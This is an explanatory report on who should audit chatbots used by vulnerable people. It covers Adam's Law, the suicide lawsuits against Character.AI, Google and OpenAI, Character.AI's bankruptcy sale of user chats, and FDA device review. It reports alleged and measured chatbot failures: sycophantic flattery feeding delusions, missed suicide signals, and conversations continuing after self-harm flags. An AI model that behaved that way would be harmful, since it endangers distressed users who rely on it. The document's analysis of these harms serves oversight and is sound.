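# Who should audit conversational AI used by vulnerable people, and how

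## The chatbots, the people at risk and what an audit is

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting likely words from patterns in a vast body of writing. People write to them about homework and recipes, and also about loneliness, grief and thoughts of suicide. Several lawsuits allege that such conversations contributed to users' deaths, and some US states have begun to require safeguards. An audit is one way to find out whether the safeguards exist and work. People disagree about who should carry it out, and courts, health regulators, consumer protection agencies, private auditors with a legal mandate and voluntary testers all have some claim to the job.

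### Three kinds of product

A general assistant is a chatbot sold for any task, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, keeps up a human-like relationship with its user over many conversations. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists the usual features of companion chatbots as expressions of affection, memory of personal details and a consistent personality, and some also offer romantic or sexual interaction. A therapy app is a chatbot offered for mental health support, whether or not a health regulator has reviewed it. One example is Slingshot AI's Ash, which runs on a model developed for mental health care.

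Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), which summarizes a workshop of clinicians, developers, policymakers and patient advocates, reports no broad consensus on what counts as an AI mental health tool. Its table of product types lists a Character.ai persona named "Trauma Therapist" under companions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, on a panel at the research institute Data & Society, asked where to draw the line between acting like a friend and giving therapeutic support, and said that builders, testers and policymakers all face that problem.

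California's Adam's Law, a statute on children and companion chatbots that became law on September 10, 2026, defines the systems it covers by their capabilities. They must give human-like responses, be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A product can meet that description without being sold as a companion, so the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the statute to reach some general assistants too. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature, argues that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is meaningless for policy because the risks come from technology and design features that all of them share.

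### Who is vulnerable, and to what

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than most people to be harmed by a chatbot because of age, mental illness, crisis or isolation. Children are the obvious example, and ten of the chatbot bills that US states passed in the first seven months of 2026 contain provisions for minors, by JCOTS's count. Adults can be vulnerable at some times and not at others. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems built around human needs, lists fatigue, grief, illness, stress and money trouble among the things that can weaken a person's ability to judge influence for a time. Fraser and colleagues likewise treat vulnerability as something everyone experiences, to a degree that depends on their circumstances and relationships.

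People with friends and family can also be vulnerable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real-world chatbot use, found that the most common source of vulnerability was social (isolation, relationship crises and conflict with other people). Depression, anxiety and trauma were also very common. Yet strong support systems appeared in these conversations more often than collapsed ones, and some people with plenty of help around them still turned to a chatbot in a crisis.

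This makes vulnerable users hard to spot from what they type. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured vulnerability by labelling each message for signs such as distress or a request for help, and separately by grouping the people who wrote the messages by their questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. Someone can score high on all three questionnaires and still send a message that looks ordinary.

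The reply to that message may look ordinary too, but whether it is safe depends on who reads it. "Trust your instincts" does little harm to someone choosing between two job offers, but a person in a manic episode who has barely slept and is about to spend their savings may take it as permission to do so.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected answers to common questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had an AI judge (a model that scores other models' replies) rate each answer's safety from 1 to 7. The judge rated every answer once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular person, written by professionals in health care or finance. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With one, the same answers scored 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable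 people and 5 or 6 for people at low risk. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five personal facts to the question so that the chatbot could adapt its answer, but this did not fully close the gap. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the team did not formally check its judge against human raters and the questions were about advice, not emotional support. The direction of the effect was the same for all three models and both subjects.

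*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-developed account of how a kind reply does harm. The team tested nine chatbots with simulated users, which are AI models that play a person in distress. Each simulated user combined one of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a false belief confirmed or leaning on the chatbot emotionally. Across 810 conversations, risk was highest where normally supportive behaviour reinforced the mechanism of the illness, as when warmth and agreement strengthen a delusion. Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on. Scores were significantly lower when the simulated user was a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims. The simulated users were instructed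 to provoke failures, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Five choices that define an audit

An audit is a structured check of a product or its maker against stated criteria, by someone who reports the result. This definition is broad, so two people who both call for "independent audits" of chatbots may mean different things. Five choices determine what a given audit involves.

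Audits differ in what the auditor examines. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing split between process audits, which look at a company's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which look at what the system does. An auditor of a chatbot can also look at what happened to its users.

An auditor can check a chatbot before release, at fixed intervals or continuously. The timing matters because chatbots keep changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, warns that a one-time check can quickly go out of date, and Stanford HAI describes chatbots whose behaviour changes from week to week.

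An audit also depends on what the auditor can access. Anyone can open an account and use a chatbot, but internal test results, staff interviews and conversation logs (the stored records of what real users and the chatbot wrote) are harder to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products.

The choice of auditor affects access to the data. Kim and colleagues note that a company's own staff have access but also a conflict of interest, while an outsider may have neither.

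The last element is the consequence if the product fails, which might be a private memo, a published grade, a fine or removal from sale. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an effective external audit to have a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, because otherwise the people who rely on the audit cannot act on it.

Four neighbouring activities often go by the same name:

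- An in-house evaluation measures how a model or product behaves, and the company does the measuring. It can be excellent work. But the company picks the questions, decides what is good enough and chooses whether anyone outside hears the answer.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. It is an instrument, which an auditor or a company can pick up, and a score alone does not settle whether a product is safe enough to sell. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that most automated benchmarks in this field score single replies, and that developers can tune a model to a fixed set of questions.
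- Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the international standard's wording, a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate, and many audits end without one.
- An investigation usually starts from a suspicion or an event, such as a complaint or a death, and tries to establish what happened and who is responsible. An audit needs no suspicion to begin.

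### One teenager, three kinds of check

Suppose a 15-year-old has used a companion app for some weeks and then mentions suicide. We can apply a real audit to this case, the "child safety audit" that Adam's Law requires for companion chatbots that admit children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which exempts until 2032 operators (the companies that make the chatbots available) with under $500 million in yearly revenue.

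If the app's operator is above that line, an auditor from outside the company must examine its internal controls, processes and systems. For an app already on the market, the first audit is due by January 1, 2029, and later audits every two years. An extra audit is required before any major update that the operator's own risk assessment shows to be riskier for children. The auditor gets all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the operator may require the auditor to review it on the operator's premises and may restrict note-taking. A bad report triggers no automatic penalty. A summary goes to the state Attorney General, who can obtain the full report for cause. Public prosecutors can sue over violations, for up to $15,000 per affected child if the violation was intentional.

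This is mainly a document audit, and it would catch a good deal. The law requires a written crisis protocol that refers children to a crisis service. When the operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a helpline. An app that relied on notifying parents and had no provision for teenagers without a linked parent would fail the audit. The auditor would also see which senior staff are responsible and how the operator tested its safeguards. But the documents would not show the reply this teenager got. The duty to act on an imminent threat begins with the operator's own determination, so an operator can have a flawless protocol even if its system fails to recognise a roundabout or half-joking mention of suicide.

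A behaviour test addresses that gap directly. A tester or simulated user opens an account as a 15-year-old, brings up suicide in several ways and scores the replies. Such tests find large differences between products. JCOTS cites a study of adolescent mental health emergencies in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. But the test uses a new account, while a real teenager may have been using the chatbot for weeks. Chu and colleagues studied 110 people's conversations with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 over four weekly sessions and found that it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. A test on the first day would have missed that decline. It would also miss what happens when the app mistakes a real 15-year-old for an adult and applies adult settings.

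Neither check establishes whether anyone came to harm. An outcome study would follow teenagers and compare outcomes such as self-harm and hospital visits between those who use the app and similar teenagers who do not. It could find benefits as well as harms that no criterion covered, or show that the crisis referral changes nothing even though it appears every time. It would have difficulty showing that the app caused any difference, because teenagers who are already struggling may be the ones who seek it out. JCOTS notes that most studies cannot rule out such factors, and that the chatbot itself may change substantially between studies. Deaths are especially hard to study because they are rare and, as Fraser and colleagues point out, coroners and clinicians seldom record whether the person had been using a chatbot.

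Studying people who have already reported harm is easier, but it can't give a rate for ordinary users. JCOTS describes an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these people told a chatbot that they were thinking of suicide, it discouraged self-harm only 56.4% of the time, which is alarming. Any outcome study would also come too late for the teenager in the example.

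### The five candidates

The possible auditors differ in where their authority comes from and in what they can force a company to hand over or do. In discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to produce documents and data. In premarket review, a regulator examines evidence before a product may go on sale. Under a 6(b) order, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demands information for a study without alleging wrongdoing.

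| Candidate | Source of authority | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Liability law, once someone sues | Documents, data and testimony through discovery; payment of damages after a judgment |
| Health regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration | Medical device law, if the product's intended use is medical | Evidence before sale through premarket review; reports of harm afterwards |
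| Consumer protection agencies, such as the FTC | Laws against unfair or deceptive business practices | Information, through 6(b) orders and legal demands in investigations; changes in conduct, through enforcement orders |
| Private auditors required by law | A statute, such as Adam's Law | The documentation the statute entitles them to; no power to fine or to stop sales |
| Voluntary testers | The company's consent, or public access to the product | Nothing |

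## The case for the courts: lawsuits over deaths and what they bring to light

Families began suing chatbot companies over deaths in October 2024, more than four years before the deadline for the first audits under Adam's Law. They could sue without a new agency or statute because liability law (the rules on who must pay for harm) already covers careless conduct and defective products. A family can bring the same claim over a general assistant, a companion app or a therapy app, without anyone first deciding whether the product is medical. If the family wins, the company pays them, and the court can also order it to change its product.

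The best argument for courts is probably the access they give to company records and staff. An auditor under Adam's Law may have to read documents on the operator's premises, but in discovery the plaintiff's lawyers can demand copies and question the people who wrote them under oath. Voluntary testers have no comparable access. Lawyers for seven plaintiffs suing OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that preparing eight cases for trial would mean questioning at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and retrieving terabytes of records. Their memorandum accompanies San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which brought the cases together. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, who track such suits, already see courts becoming central to governing technology companies.

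### Character.AI: product or speech?

Sewell Setzer III was a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, a companion app on which people talk to fictional characters. He died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had invested heavily in it. She alleges that the app passed itself off as a real person and even a lover, and that her son's mental health declined severely soon after he began using it. According to her complaint, he told a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now" and took his life moments later.

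Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection of free speech. Courthouse News reports that the company compared the case to earlier suits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. The company also argued that a ruling against it would violate the public's right to receive speech.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but let most of the case go ahead and kept Google in it. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reported that she wrote that the companies had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. The ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* quotes her as "not prepared" to treat the output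 as speech "at this stage", and she allowed the AI company to invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' words.

Conway split the claims on the other big question, whether the app is a product. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order, which treats the app as a product where the claims concern defects in it, but not where they concern "ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check clearly falls on the product side. An affectionate tone is much harder to classify, because developers choose it when they train the model, but it reaches the user only as words.

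The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argues that she got it wrong. The critics have a point about how little reasoning she gave, although a judge at this early stage decides only whether a case may continue. No higher court has reviewed the question in this case, and the ruling binds no other court. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on confidential terms.

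The settlements also covered cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. Juliana Peralta's parents filed the Colorado case in September 2025. Juliana was 13 when she died in November 2023, a few months before Sewell. Her parents allege that she told a Character.AI chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and that it kept the conversation going without directing her to help or alerting an adult. No jury heard the allegations or the companies' response.

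In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into a delusion that ended in suicide. Google responded that the chatbot had made clear it was an AI and had referred the son to a crisis line many times.

### OpenAI: from one case to dozens

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI responded that November that a full reading of Adam's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to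 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. Six of the seven users were adults.

| User | Age | Harm the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Death by suicide |
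| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

All seven lawsuits concern GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using at the time. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released it too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree (Fortune, 2025).

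In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. It seeks damages and an order requiring safeguards. Fortune (2025) described the suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg's own estate then sued separately in federal court, where OpenAI asked the judge to halt the case in favour of the state proceedings. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal, deciding only that the federal case need not wait.

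The California state cases have moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, a judge in San Francisco put twelve of them into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases and blocked new discovery motions until the court system assigned a single judge. Coordination spares witnesses from answering the same questions twelve times, but it also made the oldest case wait for the newer ones.

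By late July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. The litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). One of the newer plaintiffs is a disabled man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

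*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more individual suits were filed on October 14, the day eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say the chatbot convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. No verdict has yet been reported in any case over a chatbot user's death.

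### How a claim works

Most of the complaints combine negligence with strict product liability. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company must pay if a defect in its product caused the harm, however careful it was. Four of the November 2025 suits also try to establish negligence more directly, by alleging that OpenAI broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

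A negligence claim requires a duty of care, which companies generally owe to people whom their products could foreseeably hurt. That would seem to include a user who tells a chatbot that he wants to die. The duty is less obvious when the victim is someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. When Judge Seeborg let the Soelberg case continue, he made the related point that a company's duty to warn depends on the risks it knew about. A company may have known that its chatbot could worsen self-harm without knowing that it could contribute to violence against others.

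The plaintiff must next show a defect or, in negligence, a careless act. A plaintiff can argue that the design was unsafe, usually by pointing to a safer one the company could have used, or that the company failed to warn users. The suits against OpenAI cite as defects a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, a push to keep conversations going and constant availability. Most of these features also have good uses. A memory that might make a chatbot's flattery more effective might also let it recall that the user mentioned suicide last week. A jury would have to weigh the features against an alternative design that nobody has tried on the same person.

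Causation is the hardest part to prove. The plaintiff must show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed substantially to the death, though it need not be the only cause. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so an earlier wrong does not count as its legal cause. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant's conduct brought on a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. This may be why so many of the complaints allege that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder as well as a death.

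OpenAI treats Adam Raine's messages about earlier suicidal thoughts as evidence that he was at high risk before he used ChatGPT. This weakens his parents' case that the chatbot caused his death. But to his parents, the same messages gave OpenAI notice that he was in danger, which strengthens their case that the company had a duty to him.

In the Habib case, by contrast, the family's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If that holds up, OpenAI loses its most natural alternative explanation. But people sometimes hide their distress from everyone around them, and the absence of another known cause does not prove that the chatbot was the cause.

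A court has one advantage over the outcome studies described earlier. It needs to decide only what probably happened to one person, and it can use that person's messages, medical records and the testimony of people who knew them. A jury could reasonably find that a chatbot caused the death even though no study has measured how often chatbots cause deaths, but its verdict would be very little evidence of that rate.

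The final element, damage, is straightforward to prove after a death and more difficult for someone like Allan Brooks, who survived but alleges that ChatGPT caused delusions. Nearly all of this is untested for now. According to a Mondaq guide for AI companies, courts have let some claims past the first stage but have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for chatbots.

### What the public has learned

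Discovery gives records to the other side's lawyers, but the public may never see them. Most of what we know so far comes from complaints, which plaintiffs' lawyers write before discovery begins. The lawyers draw on the user's own chats, company statements and leaks, and present all of it in a way that favors the plaintiff.

Even so, no outside test could check some of the allegations. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If discovery confirms this, OpenAI had software that could recognise the danger, but the conversations continued anyway. A tester with a new account would see only the replies and could not tell whether the system had missed the warning signs or had flagged them and kept replying. The complaints about GPT-4o's release raise a similar question, because only internal records can show who warned whom about the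 model's flattery and what managers did next.

Companies can keep much of this secret. A protective order lets a defendant hand over documents on condition that the other side does not publish them, and the plaintiffs' lawyers in the OpenAI cases expect to need "complex protective orders". Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that she had not been allowed to see her son's final words because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

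A settlement can then keep the documents out of court permanently. This may be the right choice for the family, since it brings money sooner and spares them a trial about their child's mental health, but everyone else loses the evidence. A plaintiff's lawyer may have to promise not to disclose a defect that an auditor would have to report to someone.

Trials reveal more, because the parties present their evidence in open court. Social media litigation is further along than chatbot litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that courts in New Mexico and California reached verdicts in March 2026 that held prominent companies liable for harm to minors. These verdicts show that juries will accept claims that a digital product harmed a child, but they concern feeds and recommendations and do not settle anything about chatbots.

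### The cases that courts never see

A lawsuit needs someone who was harmed, a relative or survivor who connects the harm to a chatbot, and a lawyer willing to take the case. Many cases will lack at least one of these. An isolated adult who dies may leave nobody who knows the account password, or nobody who thinks to look. Coroners seldom record chatbot use, as we saw, so they are unlikely to point out the connection either.

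The filed cases are also very similar. By November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project together had six suits pending against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI. The first eight suits against OpenAI all blame the same model. This lets lawyers reuse experts and evidence, but the suits reveal a lot about one version of ChatGPT and nothing about hundreds of smaller companion apps.

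The product may also be gone by the time a court rules. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on reporting on the court papers, Character.AI's chief executive has said the company stopped developing its own large models and began adapting openly available ones. A judgment about the app Sewell Setzer used would still compensate his family, but it could not establish whether today's version is safe.

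### When the defendant goes bankrupt

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a procedure for dealing with debts under court supervision, on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits clearly contributed, but they may not have been the largest cause. The figures that Bot Mutiny reproduces show $56.1 million spent on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and a loss of $8–9 million a month as of August. Monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, so the company would have been short of money even without the lawsuits.

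The bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims who say it harmed them have to seek payment from limited funds alongside its other creditors. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits. Because the January settlement is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether Character.AI had already paid its share. The risk of not being paid gives plaintiffs good reason to name a wealthy co-defendant such as Google.

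The bankruptcy sale raises little money. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports that Smirks and Pangs won the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together the two bids equal about six months of the company's recent losses. Buyers in bankruptcy sales also commonly take the business without its old debts, so the app can continue under an owner who owes nothing for what happened before the sale.

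The fiercest argument is over the inclusion of people's conversations in the sale. It covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the state attorneys general, the data contains chats linked to user profiles, some of them with characters posing as therapists or doctors, and risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. An auditor would badly want to see those scores, which came to public attention only through a bankruptcy.

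On October 27 the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the data. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. At first the judge only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026) found none of them in the company's 48-page draft contract, as reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

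In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale, quoting a policy in which the company told users it did not sell personal information. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed by then was a company formed the day before its bid. It had offered $10 million under a deal that placed no privacy limits on the buyer. By the end of the month, the court had ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

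The terms of the sale have improved since the objections, perhaps because of them. Character.AI now says adults' data will move with the platform but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. The sale still needs the court's approval at a hearing in December. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the judge to pause the sale and find out how the company built its models, since it may have trained them on data it had no right to use.

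A bankruptcy court's main job is to get value for creditors, who may include families with claims. A higher price for the chats may therefore leave more money for people the app harmed. But raising that money by selling vulnerable users' private conversations is uncomfortable, and it is a poor way to design oversight.

### Whether the threat is enough

Defenders of liability can reply that counting verdicts misses the point. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and several product changes followed closely on lawsuits:

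- In October 2024, on the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced prompts directing users to suicide prevention resources and new protections for minors.
- On September 29, 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT.
- On October 29, 2025, six weeks after Juliana Peralta's parents sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

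These changes were substantial, and all of them came before a judgment. The last one removed a central feature of the product for an entire age group. Law firms are also warning technology developers about such lawsuits. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), for example, uses the Shamblin case to explain which legal theories developers should watch.

The courts' share of the credit is less certain. The companies also faced other pressure in the autumn of 2025, when the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and California passed a law on them. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement about under-18s. A company that announces a change on the day of a lawsuit must have started preparing it earlier, perhaps because it knew the suit was coming. Given the dates, liability probably played a part, particularly in the Raine case,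 but the dates don't show how much it mattered compared with the other pressures.

Liability can also discourage testing. If a company studies how its chatbot affects suicidal users and finds a problem, the study may be used as evidence against the company, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody run it. A rule requiring testing would remove the option not to test.

The threat also works best on companies with money to lose. OpenAI and Google have much more reason to worry about a judgment in five years than a small companion app that loses money every month, because they can expect to still be around to pay it. Adam's Law does not yet fill this gap. Even at its best monthly rate, Character.AI would have earned about $64 million a year, far below the law's $500 million threshold.

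## The case for health regulators

Medical device law requires a review before a product is sold, whereas a court looks at a chatbot after someone has come to harm. Any company that wants to sell a treatment for depression, whether a ten-person startup or OpenAI, must first satisfy a regulator that the treatment is safe and that it works.

People who want health regulators in charge usually start by comparing chatbots with medicines. Nobody expects patients to find out for themselves whether an antidepressant works, and a company that offers a chatbot to treat the same illness makes the same promise to the same people. Health regulation also puts the burden of proof on the company. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT caused their son's death, whereas a company applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to show that its product helps.

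The other candidates mostly don't check whether a product helps its users. A lawsuit concerns harm, and the child safety audit in Adam's Law concerns controls. But a chatbot that never says anything dangerous can still hurt a depressed person if it doesn't help and keeps them from a treatment that would. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association raised this worry at a 2025 FDA meeting, and only a test of benefit would address it.

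Clinical expertise also matters because a lay auditor with a checklist may mistake warm agreement with a delusion for kindness, while a psychiatrist would be alarmed by it. Unlike an auditor under Adam's Law, a health regulator can also refuse approval, and a company can't legally sell a product that fails premarket review.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

All of this depends on the chatbot being a medical device. US law defines a device by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, so the FDA must first establish the intended use. It can look beyond the label to advertisements, company statements and product design, so a disclaimer in the terms of use does not by itself determine the intended use if the advertisements promise relief from panic disorder.

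In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. A program that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Under a separate policy on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the FDA leaves a product alone if its maker makes only wellness claims and the product poses a low risk to users. A claim to help with relaxation or everyday stress counts as a wellness claim, but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder does not. The revision mostly concerned wearable sensors, such as watches that estimate blood pressure. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA's treatment of software that does count as a device has not changed.

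The FDA also considers some low-risk software to be a device but chooses not to enforce the requirements, which is called enforcement discretion. So two apps could run the same model and hold the same conversations, and only the one whose maker promised it would treat depression would need the FDA's permission.

Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, defends this arrangement. Its psychologist Thomas Hull argued at the 2025 meeting that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk and that existing rules already deal with the main dangers. Ash tells users repeatedly that it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied, in effect, that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records both arguments. I think most clinicians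 would agree with Zuckerman, because a person's condition can change in an evening without any change in the product's category. It is harder to decide whether a regulator should therefore go by how people actually use the product.

### From application to monitoring

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I is for low-risk products such as bandages, Class II for moderate-risk devices, and Class III for high-risk ones. Most Class I devices need no premarket review. A device's class largely determines which of three routes to market a company must take.

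- **510(k):** the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This is the usual route for Class II, and it often requires no new clinical trial.
- **De Novo:** the company has a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and nothing suitable to compare it with. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category with its own conditions, and later products can use the 510(k) route by comparison with the first.
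- **Premarket approval:** the company gives direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials. This is the route for Class III.

The FDA already has a category for mental health software that patients use alongside their usual care. It covers programs without generative AI, and its conditions include software validation, a hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials. On July 30, 2026, the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription program in this category for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

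A chatbot maker might want to use a program with fixed lessons as its comparison. Such a program can only show the patient text that someone wrote and checked in advance, so evidence that it is safe reveals little about a chatbot that composes a new reply every time. Zuckerman told the committee that 510(k) review would be inappropriate, and that the other two routes should require randomized trials.

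The company's duties continue after the sale. It must maintain a quality system, and when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 days to tell the FDA. Companies whose chatbots fall outside device law have no such duty, which is one reason the deaths in the last section came to light through families and lawyers. A significant change to the device can require a new application, although the company can get a plan for expected changes approved in advance.

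Device law can also make it harder for harmed users to sue. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned the FDA's committee that companies might use an authorization to protect themselves from liability, leaving those users with less recourse. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety. A 510(k) clearance gives companies much less protection, so the risk to future plaintiffs would depend on which route the FDA chose for chatbots.

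### The committee and the imaginary chatbot

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence the agency should seek about generative AI devices for mental health. The committee's advice is not binding. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by excluding widely available tools, which left ChatGPT outside the committee's remit.

The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical product for an adult with major depressive disorder who has refused therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that uses a large language model to imitate a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The agency then asked what would change if the maker dropped the prescription requirement, let the chatbot make the diagnosis, added other conditions or offered it to younger patients.

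| Version | Intended users | The committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| On prescription | Adults of 22 and over with diagnosed depression | Could widen access; needs strong trials, and a clinician should first evaluate the patient |
| Over the counter | Adults who already have a diagnosis | Much riskier; conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, with its own diagnosis of depression | People with symptoms but no diagnosis | Riskier again; current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidality |
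| Over the counter, for several conditions | People who feel sad and have seen no clinician | The riskiest; a very high bar for evidence |
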